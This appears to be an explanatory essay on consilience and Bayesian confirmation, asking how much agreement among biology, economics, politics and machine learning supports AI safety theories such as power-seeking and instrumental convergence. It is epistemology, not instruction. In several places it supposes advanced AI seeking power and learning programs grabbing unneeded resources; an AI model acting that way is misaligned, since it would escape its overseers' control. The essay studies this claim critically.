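# When agreement across unrelated fields should raise confidence in an AI safety theory

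## What agreement between distant fields is and why safety theories appeal to it

Consilience is the support a theory gains when separate classes of facts, studied independently, all bear it out. Philosophers of science have argued about how much it proves since the nineteenth century, mostly with astronomy and optics in mind. People now make similar arguments in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. They defend theories about how such systems will behave partly by pointing out that economics, evolution, physics, neuroscience and machine learning all seem to agree with them.

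Someone might defend the claim that advanced AI will seek power by listing examples from other fields. Natural selection has produced organisms that fight over food and territory. Markets reward firms that capture market share. With no world government above them, states arm themselves. Reinforcement learning programs, which learn by trial, error and reward, pick up whatever resources raise their score. The person concludes that AI will seek power too. How much more confident in the claim should this list make a listener who began unsure?

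The speaker is invented, but people have made similar arguments. In lecture slides on machine-learning safety, Dan Hendrycks (2024) starts from the premises that natural selection produces selfish behavior and that it may be a dominant force in AI development, and concludes that future AI agents will have selfish tendencies. *The Foundations of Political Realism* (2019) quotes the political scientist John Mearsheimer, who held that his theory of power politics requires only anarchy, meaning no ruler above the players, whether they are states, tribes, cults or gangs. That list could easily be extended to AI systems. One commenter on *What is the basis for a belief in power-seeking?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued from ordinary life that people with goals look for money and collaborators because power helps with most goals.

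### Whewell's test and Wilson's worldview

The Cambridge polymath William Whewell introduced the word "consilience" in *The Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences* (1840). He used "induction" to mean, roughly, a law that someone reaches by bringing a body of facts under one idea, as Kepler did when he saw that the recorded positions of Mars lay on an ellipse. A consilience of inductions happens when inductions from quite different classes of facts lead to the same conclusion. Whewell held that the evidence for a theory becomes much stronger when the theory lets us "explain and determine cases of a kind different from those" that its author had in view.

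The new facts have to be different in kind, and the theory has to fit them without adjustment. A theory of eclipses that correctly predicts the next eclipse has succeeded, but Whewell ranked that success lower because the new fact is of the same kind. His example of failure was the theory that light consists of particles. It explained reflection and refraction, but its defenders had to give the particles alternating "fits" to cover the colors of thin films and "sides" to cover polarization, and each further class of facts needed another addition. Whewell compared the result to a machine whose parts "hold together only while he presses them".

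Whewell thought that a theory that met both demands was certainly true, and that no false theory had ever met them. John Stuart Mill disagreed. *Hypothesis and Consilience in the Nineteenth Century* (Coko, 2023) recounts how Mill borrowed Whewell's comparison of a theory to a reading of a partly hidden inscription. Mill argued that a wrong reading that fits all the visible letters may well fit the hidden ones too, for instance if the writer contrived a double meaning. He also held that some rival theory could always account for the same facts equally well. Mill is right as a matter of logic that consilience can't make a theory certain, but it may still be very good evidence.

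The biologist E. O. Wilson revived the word in his 1998 book *Consilience*, where it means linking facts and theories across disciplines into a "common groundwork of explanation". *Consilience Revisited* (Walls, 1999) shows that his view is far from Whewell's. Wilson's central idea is that everything tangible, from the birth of stars to the workings of social institutions, ultimately reduces to the laws of physics, whereas Whewell pictured knowledge as streams that join into larger rivers, with nothing reducing to anything else. A more important difference for judging a safety theory is that Whewell described a test that a particular theory can fail, while Wilson described what he called a metaphysical worldview, about knowledge as a whole. A person can hold that worldview without knowing whether any given theory would pass Whewell's test.

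### Same quantity, same law, similar pattern

People say that fields "agree" in at least three situations, and these differ a great deal in strength.

Sometimes several methods measure the same quantity. Thomas Young calculated the wavelength of light from the fringes at the edges of shadows and got nearly the same value he had already calculated from the colors of thin films. Whewell counted this among the striking confirmations of the wave theory. If light were not a wave, there would be no obvious reason for the two calculations to give even roughly the same length.

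Sometimes one law yields correct results in several fields. The standard example is Newton's inverse-square law of gravitation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Whewell* describes in detail. Separate inductions from the moons of Jupiter and from the planets led to the same kind of force, which also covered falling bodies. Newton then extended the law to the tides without new assumptions. It also accounted for the precession of the equinoxes, a slow drift caused by a wobble in the Earth's axis, which nobody had connected with planetary orbits. In each field, the law gave a definite result that observation could have contradicted.

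Sometimes several fields show only a similar-looking pattern. Organisms, firms, states and learning programs all "compete" and "seek power", but the four cases share no measured number, and whoever lists them together has not derived them from any law. Much of the agreement comes from using the same word for different things. Power might mean territory for a wolf, market share for a firm and an army for a state. The claims about each field can also be less settled than they look from outside. Realists, for example, disagree even about what states seek. *The Foundations of Political Realism* contrasts its own account of states with Mearsheimer's, in which they try to maximize their share of total power.

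Similarity of pattern is the weakest of these forms of agreement, and it is the one that safety arguments use most. It can still be the first sign of a real law. Whewell gave a good example in the old doctrine that nature abhors a vacuum, which people used to explain pumps, siphons, bellows and cupping glasses. The doctrine was wrong, but these cases did belong together, because air pressure causes all of them. However, the resemblance didn't show where the pattern would stop. A suction pump cannot raise water more than about ten meters, which makes sense if the weight of the air pushes the water up, but not if nature simply abhors a vacuum. The observation that organisms, firms and states seek power has the same limitation, since the question is whether the pattern extends to a new case.

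### Why safety theories rely on evidence from elsewhere

The most obvious reason is that the systems in question may not exist yet. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) sets out a six-premise argument about agents much more intelligent than humans, whose first premise is that building them will become possible and affordable by 2070. Researchers can't experiment on these systems before they are built. Tests on current models are informative, but applying the results to far more capable successors requires a further argument. Researchers also can't wait for the catastrophe to confirm the theory.

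Another reason safety theories appeal to agreement between distant fields is that their claims are general. Thorstad's rough outline of the power-seeking argument, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, includes the claim that power is valuable to agents with many different goals. If that is true of agents in general, then evidence about any agents, including animals and governments, bears on it.

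The commenter on LessWrong went further and compared doubts about power-seeking to doubts about gravity. Before anyone had a mathematical theory of gravity, people expected unsupported things to fall because they had seen that such things usually do. The comparison rightly suggests that informal evidence counts, but those people had watched the same kind of object they were making predictions about. The list covers organisms, firms and states, so applying it to AI systems requires an argument that AI systems resemble them in the relevant respect.

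Five claims in AI safety and the science around it draw on agreement between fields or between unlike systems:

- Scaling laws are fitted curves, usually power laws, that relate a model's error to its size, data or computing power, and similar curves appear in other sciences.
- The claim of convergent representations is that neural networks with different designs and training, and perhaps brains as well, come to encode the world in the same way.
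- The natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world has compact summaries which many kinds of mind will learn, including the concepts humans use.
- Instrumental convergence, the basis of the power-seeking argument, is the claim that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as resources and survival.
- Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once people, or machines, make it a target.

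### Putting a number on the list

Whewell wrote that a successful prediction is "nothing strange" if the theory is true and "quite unaccountable" if it is false. The modern way to weigh evidence is much the same, except that it assigns a probability to the success in each case and compares the two.

The prior odds are the odds a person gives the theory before hearing the evidence. Someone who thinks the theory is 20% likely gives it odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the theory is true, divided by how probable it is if the theory is false. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds, which are the odds after hearing the evidence.

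posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

This is Bayes' theorem in a convenient form. The theorem gives the probability that the theory is true given the evidence, and the probability that it is false given the same evidence. Dividing the first by the second cancels the overall probability of the evidence, which is usually the hardest part to estimate.

Suppose the listener gives the power-seeking theory odds of 1 to 4, then learns that markets reward firms that capture market share. Suppose also that she would have given this finding a probability of 90% if the theory were true and 60% if it were false, since firms may chase market share for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so her odds become 1.5 to 4, a probability of about 27%.

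Suppose each of the four items on the list has the same ratio of 1.5. If they are conditionally independent, meaning that once she knows whether the theory is true, learning one item doesn't help her predict the others, she can multiply all four ratios. The product is about 5.1, which gives odds of 5.1 to 4 and raises her probability from 20% to about 56%. But if the other three items only repeat the first, because anyone who knew about markets could have guessed them whether or not the theory is true, she should stay at the 27% she reached after the first item.

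The denominator of the ratio is easier to forget, because a defender of the theory will naturally focus on how well it predicts each item. If an item was 90% likely whether or not the theory is true, the ratio is 1, and the item should not change the listener's confidence in the theory, however neatly the theory explains it.

### One world, many analogies

A listener who stays near 27% may be asked whether she denies that biology and economics study the same world. She can agree that they do without changing her estimate. The unity of science, in Wilson's sense, is the view that one web of causes runs through everything from atoms to institutions, and she can accept it without accepting that a firm resembles an organism in any particular respect. Firms merge, buy each other and copy each other's methods within a year, and their owners can vote to dissolve them. A general belief in the unity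 of knowledge doesn't settle whether such differences undermine the inference to AI, because that depends on the details of firms, organisms and AI systems.

Few people have believed in that unity more firmly than Wilson, yet he would not take political or moral lessons from ants. In *The Coherence of Knowledge*, a speech he gave the year his book came out, Wilson (1998) said that people often asked him, as an expert on ants, what humans can learn from them. His answer was "Nothing", and he called the contrary view "a major Aesopian error", though he allowed that comparing ants with people can teach certain broad principles. His own description of ants shows how arbitrary political or moral lessons would be, since a speaker could find support in it for opposite analogies. He described ants as near-perfect socialists within a colony but murderous toward other colonies, and called them the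 most warlike of all animals.

So the listener has to look at the particular list and at how its items came to agree. Four checks help, in this order. The first is whether a result in one field predicts the result in another. The second is how many chances the theory had to fit, including the results its defenders could have counted as successes and the places they searched. The third is what the fields and their interpreters share, such as a method, an assumption or a dataset. The fourth is how many different mechanisms would produce the same pattern.

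## Check whether a result in one field predicts the result in another

Agreement between fields is strongest when a theory lets us use a result from one field to predict a result in another that we couldn't have predicted without it. Wayne Myrvold's *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification* (2003) gives an example from astronomy. Mars takes 1.88 years to travel once around the sky against the background stars, and it periodically appears to stop and move backwards. If the planets circle the sun, as Copernicus held, this happens when Earth overtakes Mars. Earth completes one circuit a year and Mars completes 0.532 of a circuit, so Earth gains 0.468 of a circuit each year and overtakes Mars every 1/0.468 years, or about 2.14 years. Astronomers do see Mars move backwards at that interval.

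The older earth-centered scheme could also match both numbers. In it, each planet moves on a small circle, the epicycle, whose center travels along a larger circle around the Earth. But the general scheme doesn't relate the planet's speed on the epicycle to the speed of the epicycle's center, so someone who knew only the 1.88 years could not have worked out the 2.14. Ptolemy's finished system did tie every epicycle to the motion of the sun, but he had to add that tie as an extra condition, which someone who had not seen the observations would have had little reason to expect.

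### A constant that several fields share

To see the size of the effect, suppose that each of several fields has a constant that is equally likely to take any of ten values. If the theory is true, the constant has the same value in every field, though the theory doesn't specify which. If the rival view is true, the values are independent.

A researcher measures the constant in one field and gets 7. That result had a probability of 1/10 under both the theory and its rival, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the result favors neither. A colleague in another field also gets 7. Given the first result, this was certain under the theory but still had a probability of only 1/10 under the rival, so the likelihood ratio is now 10 in favor of the theory. Each further field that matches multiplies the ratio by ten again.

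| Matching fields | Probability on the theory | Probability on the rival | Likelihood ratio | A 1% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 1/10 | 1/100 | 10 | about 9% |
| 3 | 1/10 | 1/1,000 | 100 | about 50% |

No single measurement supports the theory on its own. All the support comes from the match between fields, and a different value in just one field would have refuted the theory.

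Suppose a defender loosens the theory so that each field can have its own constant. The theory then gives any set of results the same probability as the rival does, so the ratio stays at 1 no matter how many fields anyone measures, even though the theory still "covers" all three fields.

The table also relies on the assumption that, if the rival view is true, the values could match only by luck. But if all three laboratories had calibrated their instruments against the same faulty standard, the values would probably match whether or not the theory is true.

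### Myrvold's result

Myrvold generalized this. He measured the support that evidence e gives a theory h by how much more probable the theory makes the evidence:

support(h; e) = log [P(e | h) / P(e)]

P(e | h) is the probability of the evidence if the theory is true, and P(e) is the probability of the evidence for someone who doesn't yet know whether the theory is true. By Bayes' theorem, the evidence multiplies the probability of the theory by the fraction P(e | h)/P(e).

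He also needed a measure of how much two results tell us about each other. Their mutual information compares the probability of getting both with the probability they would have if they were unrelated:

I(e₁, e₂) = log [P(e₁ and e₂) / (P(e₁) × P(e₂))]

It is zero when the results are independent and positive when learning one makes the other more likely. (Information theorists usually average this quantity over all possible results. Myrvold applies it to the particular results that came in.) Writing I(e₁, e₂ | h) for the same quantity on the assumption that h is true, the derivation takes two lines, each of which only rearranges the definition:

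log P(e₁ and e₂ | h) = log P(e₁ | h) + log P(e₂ | h) + I(e₁, e₂ | h)

log P(e₁ and e₂) = log P(e₁) + log P(e₂) + I(e₁, e₂)

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one gives the result:

support(h; e₁ and e₂) = support(h; e₁) + support(h; e₂) + [I(e₁, e₂ | h) − I(e₁, e₂)]

The term in square brackets, the unification term, is positive when the two results are more informative about each other given the theory than without it. Myrvold later called this property of a theory "mutual information unification." The term follows from the probability calculus, so we don't need to add a rule that unified theories deserve extra credit or assume that nature is simple.

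The same algebra works for likelihood ratios. The log ratio for both results together is the sum of the log ratios for each result alone, plus the mutual information between the results assuming the theory is true, minus their mutual information assuming it is false. In the shared-constant example, neither measurement contributes anything alone, and the mutual information is log 10 under the theory and zero under the rival, so the combined ratio is 10.

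The subtraction matters for the list of power-seeking organisms, firms, states and programs, where the listener gave each item a probability of 90% if the theory were true and 60% if it were false. If the second item merely repeats the first, learning the first makes the second certain, raising its probability from 90% if the theory is true and from 60% if it is false. The mutual information is therefore log(1/0.9) if the theory is true and log(1/0.6) if it is false. The difference is −log 1.5, which exactly cancels what the second item would have added if it were independent of the first. So connections between fields count in a theory's favor only if they are stronger when the theory is true than when it is false.

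The formula gives a unification term of zero to any theory with every constant filled in, because such a theory makes each result certain, and neither result can then make the other more probable. Myrvold's answer is to assess the theory in the form it had before anyone filled in the constants. Suppose two fields both have the value 7. The theory "every field has the value 7" gets a ratio of 100, ten times what the theory gets if it leaves the shared value open. But 7 is only one of ten values that would make the open version true, so the specific version starts with a tenth of the open version's probability, and the two end up equally probable.

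Real measurements also never match exactly. In *The Confirmational Significance of Agreeing Measurements*, Casey Helgeson (2013) considers two spring scales that each give 20 readings, with a typical error of one unit per reading. He compares the hypothesis that both sets of readings reflect a single weight with the hypothesis that they reflect two unrelated weights, each uncertain by about five units either way. Identical averages favor the single weight by a factor of about 22, and the single weight is still favored if the averages differ by less than about 0.8 units. The strength of the evidence from an approximate match therefore depends on how far apart the results could have been.

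### Perrin and Avogadro's number

The most famous example helped settle whether atoms exist. At the end of the nineteenth century, some chemists still refused to assume the existence of atoms, which nobody had seen. If atoms and molecules are real, a standard amount of any substance, such as 18 grams of water, must contain a definite number of molecules, whereas continuous matter would have no such number. This number is called Avogadro's number, N.

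The French physicist Jean Perrin looked for it with a microscope, by watching tiny grains suspended in water. Gravity pulls the grains down and the jostling of the water molecules spreads them out again, so they form a miniature atmosphere that thins with height. On the molecular theory, the number of grains at height y is

n(y) = n(0) × exp(−N m g y / RT)

where m is the mass of a grain minus the mass of the water it displaces, g is the acceleration due to gravity, T is the temperature, and R is the gas constant, which chemists already knew from ordinary gases. Everything except N is measurable. Take grains 0.212 micrometers in radius and 20% denser than water, and suppose that at room temperature their number halves with every 35 micrometers of height. The formula then gives N ≈ 6.2 × 10²³. (The halving height is made up to show the calculation, but it is realistic.)

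The same grains also wander sideways. Einstein had derived from the molecular theory that their average squared displacement along one direction in a time t is RTt / (3πηaN), where η is the viscosity of the water and a is the radius of the grain. With the N from the counts at different heights, this formula gives a typical displacement of about 8 micrometers after 30 seconds. Without molecules, there would be no obvious reason for the counts to predict how far a grain drifts.

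Perrin's critics noticed that these two methods have a good deal in common. *Brownian Motion*, a historical note in the edition of Einstein's papers, recounts that they challenged his use of Stokes's formula, which gives the drag on a small sphere in a liquid. In response, he checked that the formula held for his particles. An error in using it could have distorted several of his results at once.

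Evidence from more distant fields was therefore valuable. *Dissertation on Molecular Dimensions*, a companion note, describes how Einstein recalculated N from the way dissolved or suspended particles thicken a liquid and obtained 6.56 × 10²³. That was close to the values other physicists had derived from the kinetic theory of gases and from Max Planck's formula for the radiation of hot bodies. The experimenter Bancelin got 7.0 × 10²³ from sugar solutions. The modern value is 6.022 × 10²³, so Einstein's figure was about 9% too high and Bancelin's about 16%. This is poor agreement by the standards of later physics, but if the molecular theory had been false, the figures could have differed by a factor of a thousand.

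*On the Evidential Import of Unification* (Myrvold, 2016) notes that Perrin eventually collected 13 phenomena that can all be used to measure N if atoms exist. On the ten-value model, 13 matching results would give a likelihood ratio of a trillion. Nobody should take that figure literally, because the methods were not fully independent, but the argument is still very strong after a large discount. Helgeson adds that the agreement supported both a value for N and the theory that there is such a quantity to measure, and Perrin's main conclusion was that matter consists of atoms.

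### Whether a common origin adds anything

Philosophers disagree about whether Perrin's argument worked because atoms *explain* why the numbers agree. Several have treated it as a model of "inference to the best explanation", which means accepting a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its competitors. According to Mayo (1986), Nancy Cartwright held instead that Perrin was reasoning about causes, and that controlled experiments can test causal claims independently of how well they explain things. Myrvold's formula doesn't explicitly include explanation, and Marc Lange objected to this in a 2004 reply.

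Lange pointed out that a theory can make results predict each other without explaining them. In 1905 Einstein proposed that light comes in discrete packets, or quanta, and showed that several apparently unrelated phenomena should then occur together. Under a rival hypothesis, light is not quantized but by coincidence behaves in every observable way as if it were. The phenomena predict each other equally well under both hypotheses. Lange thought the evidence still supports real quanta more, because they give the phenomena a common origin.

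Myrvold (2016) answers with an example about coins. Someone receives two records of ten coin flips, and both read HHHTTHTHHT. One hypothesis is that a single fair coin produced both records. A second is that two fair coins produced one each. A third is that there were two coins *and* their results happened to match. The matching records favor the single coin over two coins in general by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Lange would object that they favor the coincidence hypothesis by the same factor. But before anyone saw the records, the coincidence should have seemed 1,024 times less probable than two coins in general, so the update only makes it equally probable. The single coin ends up much more probable than either, unless it was very improbable at the start. On this account, Lange is right to find the coincidence hypothesis less credible, but the reason is its low prior probability. The evidence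 multiplies the probabilities of the single coin and the coincidence by the same factor, and positing a common origin adds no further support.

This seems right for anyone who accepts Bayesian updating, since it allows no increase in confidence beyond what the likelihoods support. Some philosophers try to fit inference to the best explanation into a Bayesian framework. Lange argues against one common strategy for doing so in a later paper, *Putting explanation back into "inference to the best explanation"*.

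Lange also objected that some common origins create no mutual information, and Thomas Blanchard builds his own position on this objection in *Bayesianism and Explanatory Unification* (2018). A patient has a rash across the cheeks and an inflamed lung lining. Lupus could cause both, or the patient could have flu, which explains the lungs, and a rare condition called Bloom's syndrome, which explains the rash. Once a doctor assumes lupus, the rash doesn't change the probability of the lung inflammation, and the same is true if the doctor assumes the two diseases. Myrvold's unification term therefore favors neither diagnosis, although most people still feel that lupus is more likely.

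Blanchard thinks they are responding to the priors. Suppose each of the three diseases has a 1% probability, and flu and Bloom's syndrome occur independently. Then lupus has a prior probability of 1% and the pair has 0.01%, so lupus is a hundred times more likely before the doctor considers any symptoms. A common-origin hypothesis requires only one thing to be true, while its competitor requires two. Blanchard is therefore a compatibilist, meaning he thinks that people who value unifying explanations are usually right to do so and that ordinary probability explains why. He concedes that his account can't give a genuine law any explanatory credit that a brute coincidence would lack, and calls this "a fair price to pay".

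Myrvold is warier of any general preference for common origins. If lupus were so rare that more patients had both of the other diseases than had lupus, a doctor should diagnose the pair. Ptolemy could see that a sun-centered system would tie the planets' motions together, but he thought the behavior of clouds and thrown objects ruled out a moving Earth. Given that belief, he was reasonable to reject the system. The two philosophers differ mainly in emphasis, and neither would let someone raise a theory's probability because it explains the evidence and then raise it again because the explanation is unified.

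Malcolm Forster raised a different objection in *Discussion*. He agreed that Myrvold had captured an important feature of unified theories but thought its value lies in predictive accuracy. In earlier work with Elliott Sober, Forster had argued that unified theories predict better because they have fewer adjustable parts. A theory with many adjustable parts tends to overfit, fitting the random errors in the existing data and then predicting new data badly.

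Overfitting is a real danger, but it can't fully explain why agreement supports a theory, because it becomes less of a problem as measurements improve, while the support from agreement can grow. If Helgeson's two scales gave 2,000 readings each instead of 20, identical averages would favor a single weight by a factor of about 220 instead of 22. Still, Forster's proposal suits people who care less about whether a theory is true than about what will happen in the next case, as people deciding about a new AI system often do.

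### When the existence of a unified theory is itself a surprise

In *Unification and Surprise*, Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid accept Myrvold's mathematics but think he counts too little as evidence, because he considers only observations that the theory itself could predict or rule out. They add an observation from outside that domain, that scientists looked for a unified theory of the data and found one. Most collections of facts don't allow a unified theory. If scientists had good reason to think none would fit, finding one suggests that the underlying truth is unified.

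Let p be the prior probability that the correct theory is a unified one, and let s be the probability that some unified theory would fit the available data even if the correct theory is not unified. A correct unified theory would certainly fit the data, so after someone finds a unified theory that fits, the probability that the correct theory is unified becomes

p / [p + (1 − p) × s]

In their example p is 2/11, or about 18%. If s is 1, the discovery was no surprise and the probability stays at 18%. If s is 1/10, the probability rises to 69%. They reduce this to 66% for the particular theory scientists found, to allow for the chance that another unified theory would fit equally well.

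Their best example is a slightly fictionalized history of special relativity. Before Einstein, mechanics and electromagnetism rested on principles that seemed incompatible. No measured constant in one field fixed a constant in the other, so physicists could predict little about one from results in the other. They argue that physicists would have had good reason to take special relativity seriously even without new experimental results, because a single theory was so unlikely to cover both fields.

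The argument depends on s, which is hard to estimate. Castellani and colleagues illustrate the problem with conspiracy theories, which are so flexible that someone could have constructed a plot to fit almost any events. This means s is close to 1, so a believer who is amazed that one plot explains many separate events has no good reason to be more confident in it. The argument also doesn't apply to an ideal reasoner who already knows which theories fit which data, because they would learn nothing from hearing that someone had written one down. Real scientists don't know this in advance, so they can legitimately use the argument, but its reliability depends on how well they know what else could have fitted. Mutual information is easier to check, because a critic can ask for the prediction and see whether it comes true.

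### The question to put to a theory

When a theory draws support from several fields, a critic can ask which number or ordering measured in one field determines an observation in another. In Copernicus's theory, Mars's orbital period determines the interval between its backward motions. In Perrin's work, the counts of grains at different heights determine how far a grain will drift.

In the list of power-seeking organisms, firms, states and programs, a result for one item doesn't predict the results for the others. Someone could measure exactly how hard firms fight for market share and still not know how much territory a wolf will defend, or how often a learning program will collect resources it doesn't need. Each item therefore counts only on its own, with a ratio of perhaps 1.5, and the unification term adds nothing.

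A safety theory could predict results across fields without finding anything as precise as Avogadro's number. Suppose someone proposed that animals and learning programs both hoard more when their supplies are less predictable. If a biologist ranked five environments by how much food animals store in them, programs trained in five environments with the same patterns of supply should show the same ranking. Five items can be ordered in 120 ways, so if the two rankings were unrelated, the probability of a complete match would be 1/120. A match would confirm a prediction that could have failed, but critics would still have to ask why the rankings matched, since very different mechanisms can produce the same result. For example, fluids and magnets share the numbers that physicists call critical exponents.

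## Count the chances the theory had to fit

Two unrelated rankings of five environments have a 1 in 120 chance of matching completely, but only if the researchers decided beforehand how to measure hoarding. If they instead tried ten unrelated measures and reported the one that matched best, the chance of a complete match by luck would be about 8%.

Defenders of a theory can interpret a field's results in whatever way fits, and they can choose which fields to report. Both freedoms make agreement more probable if the theory is false, which lowers the likelihood ratio.

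### Freedom to interpret a field's results

The philosopher Karl Popper did social work in Vienna with Alfred Adler, a psychologist who explained behavior by feelings of inferiority. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) recalls telling Adler in 1919 about a child whose case did not seem to fit the theory. Adler easily explained the case with his theory, though he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that he supposed Adler now counted this case as part of that experience too.

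Popper suspected that Adler's thousand earlier cases were no sounder than this one. He imagined a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. On Adler's theory, both men felt inferior and needed to prove their daring, the first by committing a crime and the second by attempting the rescue. If Adler would have counted either act as a fit, then a fit was certain whether or not the theory was true. Each case would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the combined ratio for a thousand such cases would also be 1.

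Few theories are that flexible. A theory's flexibility is the range of possible results that its defenders could have counted as a fit, and even a moderate amount greatly weakens the evidence from agreement. Suppose a theory would fit any given field 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. Each fit is then 9 times as likely if the theory is true, and five independent fits are 9⁵, or about 59,000, times as likely. Together they would raise a probability of 1% to 99.8%. Now suppose defenders would read a field as fitting 80% of the time even if the theory were false. Each fit is then only 1.125 times as likely if the theory is true, and five are 1.8 times as likely, which raises the 1% to 1.8%.

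The list of five successes looks the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a critic has to ask what the defenders would have said if the results had been different. If wolves had shared their territory, would someone who thinks that everything seeks power have called it alliance-building? If firms had given up market share, would that person have said the firms were saving their strength? Someone who can redefine "natural abstraction" after seeing what a network has learned can similarly make the theory fit different results.

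Popper would have rejected this calculation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), he thought that no evidence could make a theory even probable. He counted a theory as scientific only if an observation could refute it. The ratio replaces that yes-or-no test with a matter of degree, which is more useful here because most safety theories rule out something, but not much.

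Popper contrasted Adler with Einstein, whose theory of gravity implied that stars near the sun would appear slightly displaced during an eclipse. The astronomers who photographed the 1919 eclipse would have refuted the theory if they had found no displacement. But even they had to interpret their results. One of their three sets of measurements seemed to contradict Einstein, and they discarded it because the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. The philosopher Deborah Mayo defends that decision, while the philosopher Robert Hudson has argued that there were legitimate reasons to question it. The decision was sound if the astronomers would also have discarded measurements from a damaged mirror that agreed with Einstein.

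### The price of allowing many results

Bayesian comparison automatically penalizes flexible theories. The probabilities a theory gives to all possible results must add up to 1, so a theory that allows many results can't give a high probability to each. *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) illustrates this with an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl. One forecaster says that it will rain in Turin on three days next month, and another says that it will rain on the third, fourth and seventh. In a 30-day month, 4,060 patterns of rain fit the first forecast and only one fits the second.

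When a theory has an adjustable quantity, its probability for the evidence is an average over the possible settings:

P(e | T) = sum over all settings s of P(e | T, s) × P(s | T)

P(s | T) is the probability of setting s, given theory T, before anyone saw the evidence. A defender who quotes only the best-fitting setting leaves out the others, most of which would have failed to fit the evidence.

*Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis* (Jefferys and Berger, 1992) applies this to Mercury's orbit. The point where the planet comes closest to the sun slowly shifts, and by the 1920s astronomers had measured a shift of 41.6 arc-seconds (each 1/3,600 of a degree) per century that Newton's theory did not explain. Einstein's theory predicted 42.9, with nothing to adjust. Astronomers who wanted to keep Newton's theory had proposed an unseen planet, rings of matter around the sun, a slightly flattened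 sun, and a gravitational force that did not weaken with exactly the square of the distance. Each proposal had a quantity they could adjust to match almost any shift.

Jefferys and Berger represent this "fudged Newtonian" theory as a bell curve centered on zero, with a typical spread of 50 arc-seconds, and Einstein's theory as a narrow curve around 42.9 that allows only for measurement error. At the measured value of 41.6, the narrow curve is 28.6 times as high, so the measurement favors Einstein's theory by 28.6 to 1. The Newtonian theory could have been adjusted to match 41.6 exactly, which Einstein's could not, but it could have been adjusted just as well to match 10 or −70.

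The ratio depends on how widely the rival's predictions are spread, which is partly a matter of judgment. With a curve ten times as wide, the ratio would be about 200 to 1. The choice of width matters little in this example, because no bell curve centered on zero would bring the ratio below 27 to 1. A theory stated in words has no curve, so its critics have to guess the spread from the results its defenders have been willing to accept as consistent with it.

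### Whether facts known in advance can count

Astronomers had known about the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein published his theory. Most of the facts people cite to support theories about AI are old too. People knew that firms compete and animals fight long before anyone worried about advanced AI.

A fact can support a theory that someone built to fit it, though some philosophers have denied this. Ronald Giere argued that such a fact never had a chance of refuting the theory. Colin Howson replied with a counterexample. Someone draws a large number of tickets from an urn, finds that 30% are black, and proposes that about 30% of all the tickets in the urn are black. He built the hypothesis to fit the draws, and the draws support it very well. In Mayo's even simpler example, a teacher adds up her students' test scores and concludes that their average is the number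 she calculated.

John Worrall has a more careful version of the rule. He divides a theory into a core and some free parameters, quantities that the core leaves open. The core of the wave theory of light, for example, doesn't specify the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. A physicist can calculate it by passing the light through two slits and measuring the stripes it makes. The stripes then support that wavelength over others *if* light is a wave, but they don't show that light is a wave, because the physicist used them to set the wavelength. If the same wavelength correctly predicts what happens with a single slit, that result supports the core as well. Likewise, the draws from Howson's urn support 30% over 60% if someone is drawing the tickets at random, but they do little to support that assumption.

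On Worrall's view, a fact supports a theory's core if it wasn't used to set a free parameter. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2014), he explicitly denies that it matters whether the theory or the evidence came first. The shift in Mercury's orbit therefore counts fully for general relativity, because Einstein had no free parameter to set with it.

Steele and Werndl (2016), in *Model-Selection Theory*, show that Worrall's rule holds exactly only in special cases. They compare two formulas that each have three adjustable numbers:

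z = ax + by + c

z = dx + ey² + f

With no measurement error, three observations determine all three numbers in each formula. If the two formulas and their possible settings all began equally probable, those observations favor neither formula. In the example, a fourth observation has x = 3, y = 4 and z = 10. The fitted upper formula gives 10 and the fitted lower one gives about 11.1, which rules out the lower formula.

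When measurements contain error, this division disappears, and the same data can both set a theory's parameters and support its core. Steele and Werndl describe climate scientists who used humidity records from 1973 to 2003 to estimate how strongly the air's moisture responds to natural and human influences, and also to argue that natural influences alone could not explain the trend. A Bayesian can accept this, because a model that fits badly at almost every setting loses probability even though its supporters may choose the best setting.

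Steele and Werndl are right about the logic, and Worrall's rule is still a good first approximation. How much a fact supports a theory depends mainly on how many other results the theory could have accommodated. If its defenders would have needed a different theory to explain the opposite fact, the fact supports the theory even if it was known before the theory was proposed.

A prediction made in advance can still give an outsider stronger evidence than a fit to known results. Patrick Maher imagined one person who correctly predicts 99 coin flips and another who watches the flips and then recites them. Both then predict heads for the hundredth flip. Most people trust the predictor more, because 99 lucky guesses are far less likely than some method that works. Marc Lange pointed out that the difference vanishes if the flips alternate between tails and heads, since anyone can then see the pattern.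 So advance prediction matters most when outsiders can't tell from the theory itself whether it was adjusted to fit the evidence. They usually can't tell with a verbal theory about AI, because nobody can count its free parameters and its author knew most of the evidence before writing it.

### Freedom to choose the fields

Searching many places and reporting the best match makes a chance match more likely. Particle physicists named this the look-elsewhere effect, and in one of their examples two independent teams agreed.

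In late 2015, ATLAS and CMS, two detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, both recorded more pairs of photons than expected at an energy of about 750 gigaelectronvolts. A new particle could have produced the extra pairs. The probability of such a large excess occurring by chance at that energy was 0.005% for ATLAS and 0.03% for CMS. But each team had searched a wide range of energies, and the probability of such a large excess occurring by chance somewhere in that range was about 2% for ATLAS and 5% for CMS.

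Hooper (2023), in *What Makes A Discovery?*, calculates that if the ATLAS result is treated as confirming the one from CMS, the probability of chance producing their agreement is only about 5 in a million. Physicists wrote roughly 500 papers about the excess before it faded as more data came in. Hooper attributes the coincidence to the many thousands of searches physicists had carried out at the collider. If they had carried out 10,000, the probability of a coincidence this striking turning up somewhere would be about 5%.

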